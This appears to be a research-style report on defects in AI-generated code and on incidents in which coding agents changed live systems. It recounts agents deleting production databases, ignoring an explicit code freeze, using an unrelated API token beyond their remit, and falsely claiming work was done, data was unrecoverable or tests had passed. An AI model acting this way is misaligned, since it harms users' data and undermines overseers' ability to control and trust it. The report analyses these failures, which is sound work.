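*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 open models could copy lists of long decimal numbers into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41% of 2,200 runs were perfect, and the best model made no mistakes. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 runs was perfect, and the best attempt at copying 500 numbers contained 271 of them.

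Probability explains part of this. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent, the chance of copying all *N* items correctly is *q* to the power *N*. At 99.9% accuracy per item, a model would copy a list of 500 items perfectly about 61% of the time. The measured results were much worse than a fixed *q* would predict, because accuracy per item also fell as the lists grew.

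This is weak evidence about the agents that companies use now. The models were small or old by current standards, and Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length cut off some of the long answers. Random digits are also harder to copy than code, because they have no grammar or meaning to help the model recover after an error. In the sketch.dev case, however, the meaning of the surrounding text seems to have made the mistake more likely.

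Refactoring that involves rewriting gives a model more room for error. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) tested refactorings from six models by running the original and refactored code on many generated inputs and looking for different outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed what the code did. The rate was about 26% both for performance improvements and for a type of refactoring that needed less restructuring, so asking for less restructuring was not much safer. The best results came from a group of models that included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the code consisted of small programming exercises.

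### The clipboard

The sketch.dev engineers responded by giving their agent a clipboard, so that it could move code without retyping it. The agent identifies the text to move, and the editing tool stores it under a name. When the agent later gives that name, the tool pastes the text. A separate option adjusts the indentation, which often needs to change in the new location. If the agent's version of the text differs from the file only in spacing, the tool usually stores the file's version.

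The tool's instructions tell the model to use the clipboard even for code it plans to edit after moving. The agent therefore copies the code exactly before editing it, which separates deliberate changes from accidental ones. Haque and colleagues likewise recommend letting the model decide what should happen while an ordinary program does the copying.

boldsoftware's *Sketch* project page says that the agent has since evolved into one named Shelley. Shelley switches the clipboard on by default, but *toolset.go*, a file in its source code, gives the full editing tool only to models with "sonnet" or "opus" in their names. All others get a simplified version without the clipboard, on the grounds that weaker models struggle with complicated tools. Weaker models are probably also the ones that make the most copying mistakes. And a model that has the clipboard can still choose to retype the code.

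Schneier calls the outage a failure of "processing integrity", meaning that the data went in correct and the processing corrupted it, and argues that this exact failure is much easier to patch than the larger problem is to solve. The clipboard is an example of such a patch. It could have prevented the sketch.dev outage, but it doesn't help when a change consists of new text, as with the payment retry or the compulsory postcode, because there is no correct original to copy.

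### Anthropic's thinking-history bug

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem describes a fault of that other kind, in new code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and commands are available to the model on each turn.

Processing a long conversation history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers cache the processed conversation and reuse it when the next message arrives. If the user is away long enough, the cache expires and the servers must process the whole history again at the next message. To reduce that work, Anthropic's engineers planned for Claude Code to clear the old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, send the shorter history, and then go back to keeping the reasoning as before.

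The change shipped on 26 March. It used an existing option in Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the rest. The option worked, but once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code kept applying it to every later request in that session.

Suppose a developer returns from lunch and the model then reasons through ten more steps. The intended design would have kept its notes from all ten steps in the history, but the bug kept only the last one. If the developer sent a message mid-task, that started a new turn, and the model lost its reasoning behind the task. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools.

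The bug also increased the processing needed for many requests, although the change was meant to reduce it for one. A cache is useful only if the earlier part of the conversation stays the same. Discarding reasoning on every turn kept changing that part, so the servers had to reprocess more of the history each time. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users who were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

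Anthropic traces the bug to the interaction between Claude Code's conversation management, the API, and extended thinking (the feature that produces the model's reasoning). Each did something sensible by itself. Claude Code requested a shorter history, the API shortened it, and the model reasoned from what it received. But together they broke the invariant that the model must keep the reasons for its current work while that work continues.

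The postmortem contains no code, so it is hard to say how visible the mistake was in the edited lines. The design called for clearing only once, and an engineer might have noticed that nothing switched the option off afterwards. However, an AI reviewer that Anthropic later tried on the change found the bug when it could also read the related repositories, which is evidence for the "locally plausible" reading.

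Finding the cause took Anthropic more than a week. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers. One was a test of message queuing on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the versions customers used. Around the same time, two other changes were making Claude's answers worse for different groups of users, so the combined complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after shipping it.

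Anthropic did not say in the postmortem whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so AI authorship is quite likely, but that is based on the company's code in general, not on evidence about this change. Under the grades used for outages, it would be a suspected case at most. It is still useful because Anthropic explained the mechanism in detail, and it would be the same whoever wrote the code.

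### Do agents act on false beliefs that they form early?

A change may look right but be wrong because the agent adopted a false belief early on and based its later steps on it. Those steps are consistent with each other, so a reader who shares the belief finds nothing to object to.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, provide the most detailed evidence on this. They studied 1,794 complete runs of coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, using seven models and three scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools). In this benchmark, agents work through a command line and pass only if the final state of the system satisfies a set of tests. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, an AI drafted an account of what went wrong, then two people independently checked the run and settled the labels. The researchers looked in particular for the decisive error, the one that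 determined the failure.

The most common cause of decisive errors was a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment (30.7%), followed by a gap in the agent's knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed within reach and ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. This group includes three smaller categories, such as misread output.

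The errors also came early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs were past the point of recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the entire site in the wrong folder. Each page could have been good on its own. The mistake surfaced at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and got an error because it was not in a repository. In another run, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means the program for running commands as administrator is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and set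 everything up elsewhere.

The study supports the explanation for a large minority of failures. If "false belief" also covers ignored requirements and misread messages, it accounts for a majority, but the term is then very broad. About a third of the decisive errors came from a lack of knowledge or skill. The timing figures are also less certain than they look, because the annotators already knew how each run had ended, which makes it easier to pick out an early step as decisive.

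In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one early error. Successful and failed runs differed in how the agents responded to warnings: the agent acted on at least one error message before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. This matters for production because many faults that look plausible locally produce no error message. For example, a payment retry that charges a customer twice returns a success message both times.

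Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second AI could detect a failing run from its opening steps. Given only the task's name, this monitor detected 15% of the runs that were already going to fail because of a false premise. When it was also given the task's main requirements, it detected 32%. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the detection rate rose from 3% to 22%. The agent's behaviour often looked reasonable until the monitor could compare it with the requirement it was breaking. An engineer faces the same difficulty when reading a few edited lines without the rest of the system.

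These results may not apply to production, for two reasons. The models date from 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks. More importantly, a run in the study counts as failed when it fails the benchmark's tests, whereas a faulty change usually reaches production because it passed its tests. Agents may go wrong in the same way in both situations, but the study cannot show that.

The explanation also doesn't fit every incident. The model at sketch.dev could have written `continue` without a false belief about the system. The closest of the study's categories is "capability limitation", in which the agent carries out a reasonable plan incorrectly. This category accounts for 8.8% of decisive errors.

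### People make the same mistakes

Humans also make changes that look right but break the system. Programmers confused `break` and `continue` long before language models existed, and human engineers regularly violate rules defined in someone else's code. Microsoft's faulty gateway update also looked reasonable in isolation, and nothing Microsoft has published suggests that an AI wrote it. Anyone who reads only about AI incidents may wrongly conclude that these mistakes are new.

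Transcription is the strongest case for a real difference between engineers and agents. An experienced engineer who moves 200 lines of code might put them in the wrong place or forget to update something that refers to them, but will almost never change a word in the middle, because the editor does the copying. An agent that retypes the lines can change a word anywhere in them. This difference comes more from the tools than from the model, and agents can largely avoid these errors by using a clipboard or an ordinary file-moving command.

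Engineers and AI agents can both lack context about a system, though to different degrees. Someone who has worked on a payment system for five years may remember the last time it charged people twice. An agent knows what is in its instructions and what it reads during the session, and the reason for an odd-looking rule may be in neither. Every, a technology publication, describes the result in its account of launching Proof, its own AI-built product. Coding models often fixed the immediate problem without looking for its root cause, and without guidance this threatened to turn the code into a patchwork of quick repairs. A newly hired engineer also lacks the memories of a longtime one, and an agent can read far more of the code in an hour than a new hire can in a week, so the agent's disadvantage is greatest for rules that nobody has written down.

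Shipping more changes leads to more failures, even if an AI-authored change is no more likely to be faulty than a human one. Suppose that one change in 1,000 breaks a hidden invariant. A team that ships 200 changes a month will have such a fault about every five months. If agents let the same team ship 2,000, it will have about two a month, with the same number of people who remember how the system works. Each engineer also writes a smaller share of the code, so when a service slows down and the database seems to be at fault, there may be nobody on duty who remembers writing the loop that caused the problem.

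## What kinds of defect recur in AI-written code?

The sketch.dev loop and the Claude Code bug are two faults that their owners happened to explain, but finding out which kinds of defect recur takes a larger collection. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) gathered faults that developers blamed on AI, and most often found code that did the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues ran automatic checkers on AI-authored commits and mostly found untidy code that still worked. Their results differ largely because the two teams searched in different ways.

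### Faults that developers blamed on AI

Tufano and colleagues searched the messages of public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025. A matching message had to contain a word for repairing, a word for a problem, and a phrase such as "caused by" within 20 characters of the name of an AI tool, as in "Fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search covered 17 tools and returned 914 commits.

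Two researchers read each commit independently and found that only 230 repaired AI-generated code. Another 485 were false alarms, such as "fix issues reported by Copilot", where the AI had found the fault. The remaining 199 were duplicates or no longer accessible. When a message was ambiguous, such as "Fix bugs by Cursor", which could mean that Cursor had caused the bugs or fixed them, the researchers looked through the repository for evidence and rejected the commit if they found none. Although the search was strict, about two-thirds of the commits that the researchers could check were false alarms, which is a good reason not to count AI faults by keyword alone.

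Commits don't show mistakes that developers catch before saving their work, so the team also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub. They chose conversations that contained code and an apology from the chatbot. Of the 1,863 exchanges in them, 453 contained a visible coding mistake. Interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools added 185 descriptions of faults.

The resulting list has 87 types of fault in eight categories. Fifty of the types were in none of five earlier classifications, which were based on models solving benchmark exercises. The numbers in brackets in the table are counts of instances, each of which is one commit, exchange or interview passage.

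| Category | Share of instances | Frequent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 38.8% | Mishandled data (77), unsuitable algorithm (71), faulty logic or missed cases (65), incomplete features (50) |
| Build and static errors | About 25% | Names that refer to nothing (94), syntax and type errors (87), wrong file paths (31) |
| Maintainability and readability | 11.8% | Poor structure (71), duplicated code (26) |
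| Configuration and infrastructure | 6.1% | Missing or incompatible dependencies (17) |
| Performance | 4.2% | Unnecessary computation or data |
| Testing | 4.0% | Tests that expect the wrong result |
| Documentation | 3.6% | Incorrect or unclear explanations |

The eighth category covers faults in what users see, such as broken layouts.

A typical data fault is a made-up value. In one project, Copilot updated a script to download version 3.5.2 of the encryption library OpenSSL instead of 3.5.1. The script also contained a checksum, a string computed from the file, to confirm that the download was intact. Copilot was right to change the checksum for the new version, but it couldn't work out the correct value from the code it had, so it invented one that would have made the script reject the correct file.

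When an algorithm is unsuitable, small repairs don't help because the whole approach is wrong. One developer asked ChatGPT for a program that would restore stress marks, the symbols showing which syllable to emphasise, after other processing had removed them. The program treated each mark as punctuation and split the word in two. ChatGPT then adjusted the spacing, the punctuation and the word matching in turn, but every version still treated stress marks as punctuation.

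Logic faults are smaller. The most common is a missed case (44 instances). For example, ChatGPT wrote code that assumed every batch of data would contain a list called `items`, and it crashed when the developer ran it on a batch without one. Other code adds behaviour that nobody requested. A developer who repaired a polling app complained that Copilot's code had been sorting the answers alphabetically "for no reason".

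AI tools also call real functions that are wrong for the job (36 instances) or pass them the wrong values (32). In the TypeAgent project, Copilot used `selectRelevantChunks()` where the code needed `selectChunks()`. The developer at first thought the data type was wrong, and blamed "my poor review skills" as well as Copilot. In another case, ChatGPT wrote a program that tried to detect the Caps Lock key using code 20, which meant the letter T in the library it used.

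Incomplete features often come from long conversations. A developer writing in F# asked ChatGPT to add a `Yield` method, and it did. When the developer then asked for the code to support more types of data, ChatGPT rewrote it and left out the `Yield` methods.

The most common build error is a call to a function that doesn't exist (69 instances). In one conversation, ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type of object that had no such function. The developer reported the error, and after several attempted fixes ChatGPT made a version of the same mistake again. Duplication, where the model writes a function that already exists, is less harmful. One developer found that ChatGPT had rebuilt an entire screen component that the project already had.

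Comparing commits with conversations gives a rough idea of which faults developers miss at first. The sample contains about twice as many faulty exchanges as faulty commits, so a fault type equally common in both should appear about twice as often in the exchanges. Unsuitable algorithms appeared in 54 exchanges and only 7 commits, while incorrect conditions appeared in 4 exchanges and 11 commits, and inadequate error handling in 1 exchange and 12 commits. A program with an unsuitable algorithm usually fails the first time somebody runs it, whereas a missing error handler causes no trouble until an error occurs, by which time the code is in the project. The counts are small, and selecting conversations by their apologies favours faults that users noticed, but the pattern fits the sketch.dev outage, where the faulty line ran only after a request had failed.

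The table counts only faults that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and recorded in public, so its shares are not failure rates. Most developers who fix a bug don't write down which tool caused it. Sorting faults into 87 types also depends partly on judgement. Before discussing their labels, the two readers agreed on even the broad category for only 65% of commits.

The study is also a poor guide to which defects reach production today. Build errors account for 58 of the instances found in commits, and some are as basic as an unbalanced bracket, which an automated check would normally catch before release. Many tools from 2022 to 2025 only suggested code, while current agents also run it, which has probably made syntax errors and invented functions much rarer in finished changes. Running the code helps less with missed cases, because an agent has to identify a case before testing it.

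The researchers also identified causes for some of the faults. They attributed 116 to the model, including 28 where it lost context in a long conversation. They attributed 70 to the user's request, including 43 where the requirements were incomplete.

### Automatic warnings in 302,600 commits

Liu and colleagues used static analysis, in which a program checks code against a list of rules without running it, so their study did not depend on anyone noticing a fault. They ran three such programs, Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep, on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in 302,600 AI-authored commits from 6,299 repositories, excluding tests and configuration files.

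To identify which problems the AI had introduced, the researchers ran the same programs on the versions of each file from just before and just after the commit. They treated a warning as an old problem if it appeared at about the same line in both versions. They attributed it to the AI if it appeared only in the later version, on a line that the commit had changed.

This method works for faults in the edited lines, but it misses some that an edit causes elsewhere. For example, if an agent deletes a constant that an unedited line still uses, the checker reports an undefined name on that line. The method doesn't attribute the warning to the commit, because the commit didn't change that line.

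| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share | Commits affected | Most frequent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | Catching every kind of error indiscriminately (41,374) |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Using a name that nothing defines (23,856) |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | Building file paths in a way that could expose other files (8,677) |

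A code smell is a feature that makes code harder to understand or change without necessarily making it wrong. One example is indiscriminate error handling. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, Claude Code added a few lines that read a data file and silently carried on if anything went wrong. A damaged file would look the same as a missing one, and the person investigating would have no error message to start from.

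About 91% of the commits introduced no issue that the checkers could detect. Correctness issues were especially concentrated, appearing in only about one commit in 180, at roughly 18 per affected commit. One likely explanation is that a single missing definition produces a new warning everywhere the code uses the name. The number of affected commits, rather than the number of issues, is therefore the better guide to how often AI makes such mistakes.

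AI-authored commits also fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-authored commits with human ones, so none of these figures shows that AI writes worse code than people.

The researchers checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. More than half of those tracked were under three months old, so developers had little time to remove them, but the share still present was almost the same (22.8%) for problems more than nine months old. The count treats a problem as resolved if its file was deleted or rewritten, so problems that disappeared were not always fixed on purpose.

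### Why a warning is not an incident

A static-analysis warning may never lead to an outage. When two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, they found 14 false alarms. Even a real problem may be harmless, such as an unused variable that never affects users. A harmful defect can cause an outage only if people run the code under the conditions that trigger it.

Two of the study's cases show the range of defects. Devin, a coding agent, edited Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, so that one function passed on a value called `cache` that it had never defined. The defect was limited to that function, but anyone who called the function got an error, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In December 2024, Devin also added a request to a web search service without a time limit, and the limit was still missing when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version. This defect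 is latent and may never cause an incident. The code works whenever the search service answers, but the program may wait forever if the service stops responding.

Code can also cause an incident without triggering a checker's warning. At sketch.dev, the code used `continue` where it needed `break`. The `continue` was valid, and a general-purpose checker has no rule that could detect the mistake. Counting warnings therefore overstates the danger from untidy code and misses some of the faults that have taken services down.

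### A missing check in Cloudflare's OAuth library

Security flaws are easier to study than most faults because organisations publish records of them. One of the clearest records concerns a library from the network services company Cloudflare. The library handles OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without learning the password.

Suppose a calendar app wants to read someone's email. The exchange has three steps:

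1. The app sends the person's browser to the email service, with the app's name and a return address.
2. The email service asks the person to approve, then sends the browser to the return address with a temporary code.
3. The app trades the code for a token, which gives it access to the account.

Each app registers its return addresses in advance. The email service should check the address against that list before it sends the code in step 2, and again when the app trades the code in step 3. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, Cloudflare's library checked the address only in step 3.

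An attacker could therefore create a link that named the real calendar app but gave the attacker's own return address. Many services don't ask for approval again if the person has already approved the app. On those services, visiting a malicious website could be enough to send the code to the attacker, who might then be able to impersonate the victim. The check in step 3 was much less useful because by then the code had already been sent to the attacker.

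OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, rates the problem as medium severity, 6.0 on a ten-point scale. Cloudflare fixed it in version 0.0.5, and users could protect themselves only by upgrading. Neither database describes an actual attack, so this is a confirmed vulnerability but not a known incident.

Claude wrote most of the library. Cloudflare's project description says that security experts familiar with the relevant standards checked every line against them. The author had started as a sceptic, expecting to laugh at the results. Yet the library lacked a check that the NVD entry calls "a basic, well-known requirement". A note in the entry on the author's behalf says he knew about the requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

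Lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation. The note doesn't explain how the other reviewers missed the gap, but the flaw suggests two reasons. First, comparing each line of code with the standard wouldn't reveal missing code. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to take each requirement in the standard and look for the lines that met it. Second, the library did check return addresses in step 3, so a reviewer looking for such a check would have found one and could reasonably have moved on.

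The tests didn't cover this case either. Miggo, a security company, reports that the fix included a new test that sends an unregistered return address and checks that the library rejects it.

Responsibility is hard to divide between Claude and the author. The author took the blame, but it is unclear from the note whether he ever asked Claude for the check. Claude didn't add it unprompted, although the public standard covers it at length.

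A second flaw in the same library became public at about the same time. It involved PKCE, a safeguard that makes a stolen code useless to anyone except the app that began the exchange. The app invents a secret, sends a scrambled version of it in step 1 and reveals the original in step 3. The library included PKCE, but according to OpenCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), an attacker could bypass it completely. To catch the flaw, a reviewer would have had to check whether every request was required to use PKCE, not just whether the library included it.

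### Where could someone notice each defect?

The defects also differ in how much a person or a checking program must see to notice them. Some are visible in the diff, the changed lines shown in a pull request. Others can be noticed only by looking at the rest of the repository as well, and still others only in the running system, with its real data and outside services.

| Where the defect is noticeable | Examples |
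|---|---|
| In the diff | Broken syntax; poll answers sorted for no reason; the deleted `Yield` methods; errors silently ignored; a web request without a time limit |
| In the whole repository | A second copy of an existing screen component; `selectRelevantChunks()` in place of `selectChunks()`; a return address checked in one place but not the other |
| Only in the running system | The invented OpenSSL checksum; the key code that meant T; the batch of data without an `items` list |

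The table gives the earliest point at which each defect could be detected, not when anyone noticed it. For example, the misordered poll answers were visible in the diff, but the developer may well have discovered the mistake by looking at a poll. Changes that look plausible on their own but are wrong for the system as a whole belong in the second and third rows.

Some defects are hard to classify. Anyone who reads the whole function in Firecrawl can see that `cache` is undefined, but a diff may show only part of the function. The OAuth flaw is in the second row because comparing the two steps shows that only one had a check, but a reader also needs the standard to know that both checks are required.

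Tools can reveal defects earlier. A compiler looks up every name in a project within seconds, so it can catch a call to an invented function without a person who knows the code. Running the OpenSSL script once before merging would have exposed the problem with the checksum. Ordinary checkers help much less with the duplicated component, since both copies are valid and work.

The sorting also helps explain why the two studies rank defects so differently. Liu and colleagues used checkers that mostly examine one file at a time, so nearly all the warnings concern problems visible in the diff or the surrounding file. Tufano and colleagues relied on developers who had often run the code, so they found more faults that depend on real data and outside services.

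Defects that can be found only by running the system also differ in how soon they appear. The invented checksum stops the first build that uses it, but code that expects an `items` list can run for months before a batch arrives without one.

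## What goes wrong when an AI agent changes a live system directly?

A faulty line of code usually has to go through review, tests and a release before it can harm anyone. An agent with access to a live system can skip all three, because its commands take effect immediately. Rollback also helps much less, because reverting code doesn't restore a deleted database, which requires a backup.

Even a person who sees the command may have little information to check it against. An instruction to delete a numbered disk looks the same whether the disk holds temporary data or a company's customer records. In the two best-documented cases, at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the command worked as designed, and the mistake was about what it would delete.

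### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He described that night in a postmortem in the newsletter alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and gave more details in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

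The work relied on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists, so the same two words can remove three test servers or an entire business. The loss took five steps:

1. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate, and he overruled it.
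2. He had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of existing infrastructure and planned about a hundred new resources, where he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already started creating them when he stopped it.
3. He asked Claude to delete only the new duplicates. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
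4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. He didn't notice.
5. Claude had trouble removing the remaining duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

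The agent argued in step 5 that Terraform should remove the duplicates because it had created them. That would have been sound before step 4, but the command became dangerous once the correct state file arrived. Fortune traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation.

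The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. One of the database's tables held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's service deleted the automatic backups with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

All of this comes from Grigorev, the customer, including what Amazon's staff told him. He teaches Terraform and the story embarrasses him, so he had little reason to invent it. His two accounts differ slightly on how far he agreed to the agent's idea. In the postmortem he says he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers liking the idea.

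### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

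According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. To do so, it used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also be used to delete volumes. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

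When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is newly generated text that may not match what caused the behaviour. The explanation fits the sequence of events, and Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's explains how an agent working in staging came to use a production volume's identifier.

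The customer and the vendor disagree on other points:

| | Crane (customer) | Abdelwahab (vendor) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token can do everything, and the setup steps gave no warning | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup steps made the broadest one the easiest to create |
| Backups | Railway kept them on the same volume, so they went with it | Separate offsite copies survived, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
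| Data | The newest usable copy was three months old | Railway recovered everything |

The last row reflects when Crane was writing, about 30 hours after the deletion and before the recovery that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* later reported. By then the deletion had harmed other businesses. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

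Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about tokens. Railway could limit a token to one project or environment, and a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane also wanted tokens limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses, and the limits Abdelwahab describes don't do that. Abdelwahab also admits that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program sending the same request had no undo period. His admission deserves weight because it counts against Railway. His remark that the agent "skipped past" existing protections is a little generous to Railway, since the route the agent used had no undo period.

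### The ignored code freeze at SaaStr

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app there. According to SaaStr, when database queries came back empty, the agent responded by running destructive commands. The commands deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

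Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent changes to production. He had told the agent to stop making changes and warned it eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so this one existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still change anything. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data.

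The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr recovered its records, and The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but it also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so the false claim could equally have been a confident guess.

In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development and called this "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would conduct a postmortem. He also stressed that users could restore a backup with one click. This is compatible with Lemkin's experience, because the agent told him the feature didn't exist, although it did. The detailed sequence of events, including the empty queries and the eleven warnings,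 comes from Lemkin.

Similar reports have continued with newer models, but the evidence is thinner. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report from July, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the lost data. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) relays a claim that an agent erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security and benefits from a high number.

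### What users report to issue trackers

Deleted databases make news, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 reports about 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code, from issue trackers, the public pages where users report problems with a tool. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, defined as unintended harm during normal use, and selected 789. Human readers then confirmed 547 of these, after removing setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs that did no operational harm.

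The lead author drafted a list of failure types from published research and 118 of the reports. Two more annotators trained on 100 reports, then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 and agreed almost perfectly with the lead author. A report can have several labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
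| Destructive operations, such as deleting data or code | 134 | 24.5% |
| Acting outside permitted access | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier decisions or the project's state | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming to have done something it had not | 86 | 15.7% |
| Inventing evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Exposing passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

In one report, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then said it had undone the edit, but the edit was still in place. It also added a library without checking that the hosting service could run it, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback.

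Other damage took much longer to appear. An agent asked to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill of about $2,400 for something that should have cost roughly $30.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, or 60%, as high or critical in severity. More than 65% of the reports came from bug fixing or from setup and configuration, and about two-thirds of the failures in each group were severe. So most of the severe failures arose in ordinary work that wouldn't have seemed dangerous.

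Al Hasan and Biswas go further and conclude that the risk of catastrophe rises directly with an agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. In the two leading tasks, 65% and 68% of failures were severe, only slightly more than the 60% overall. For optimisation and documentation, they report that more than half of the failures fell in the three lower grades, so nearly half could still have been severe. Bug fixing may also lead the list simply because developers ask agents to do so much of it. They acknowledge that they cannot calculate a failure rate for any task from their data.

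Issue trackers also select for bad outcomes. People rarely report small annoyances, never report sessions that went well, and can't report damage they haven't found. Engineers at large companies may not be allowed to describe their employer's systems publicly. The 60% therefore describes failures that people reported, and many of those involved code or files on a developer's own machine, not a live service.

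The paper's explanations for the failures need similar caution. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 44.6% of the failures to agents giving an instruction too little priority, but the reports seldom show what happened inside the agent, and some of the quoted evidence is the agent's own apology. In a closer look at 15 reports, they traced nine failures to the model and six to the software around it.

### How often do agents depart from instructions?

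Session logs are less selective because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

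That is about eight episodes for every ten sessions, though some sessions had several and many had none. In 38% of the episodes, or about three per ten sessions, the agent broke an explicit constraint. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for instance by saying that an upload had succeeded when it had not. Some episodes fell into more than one category.

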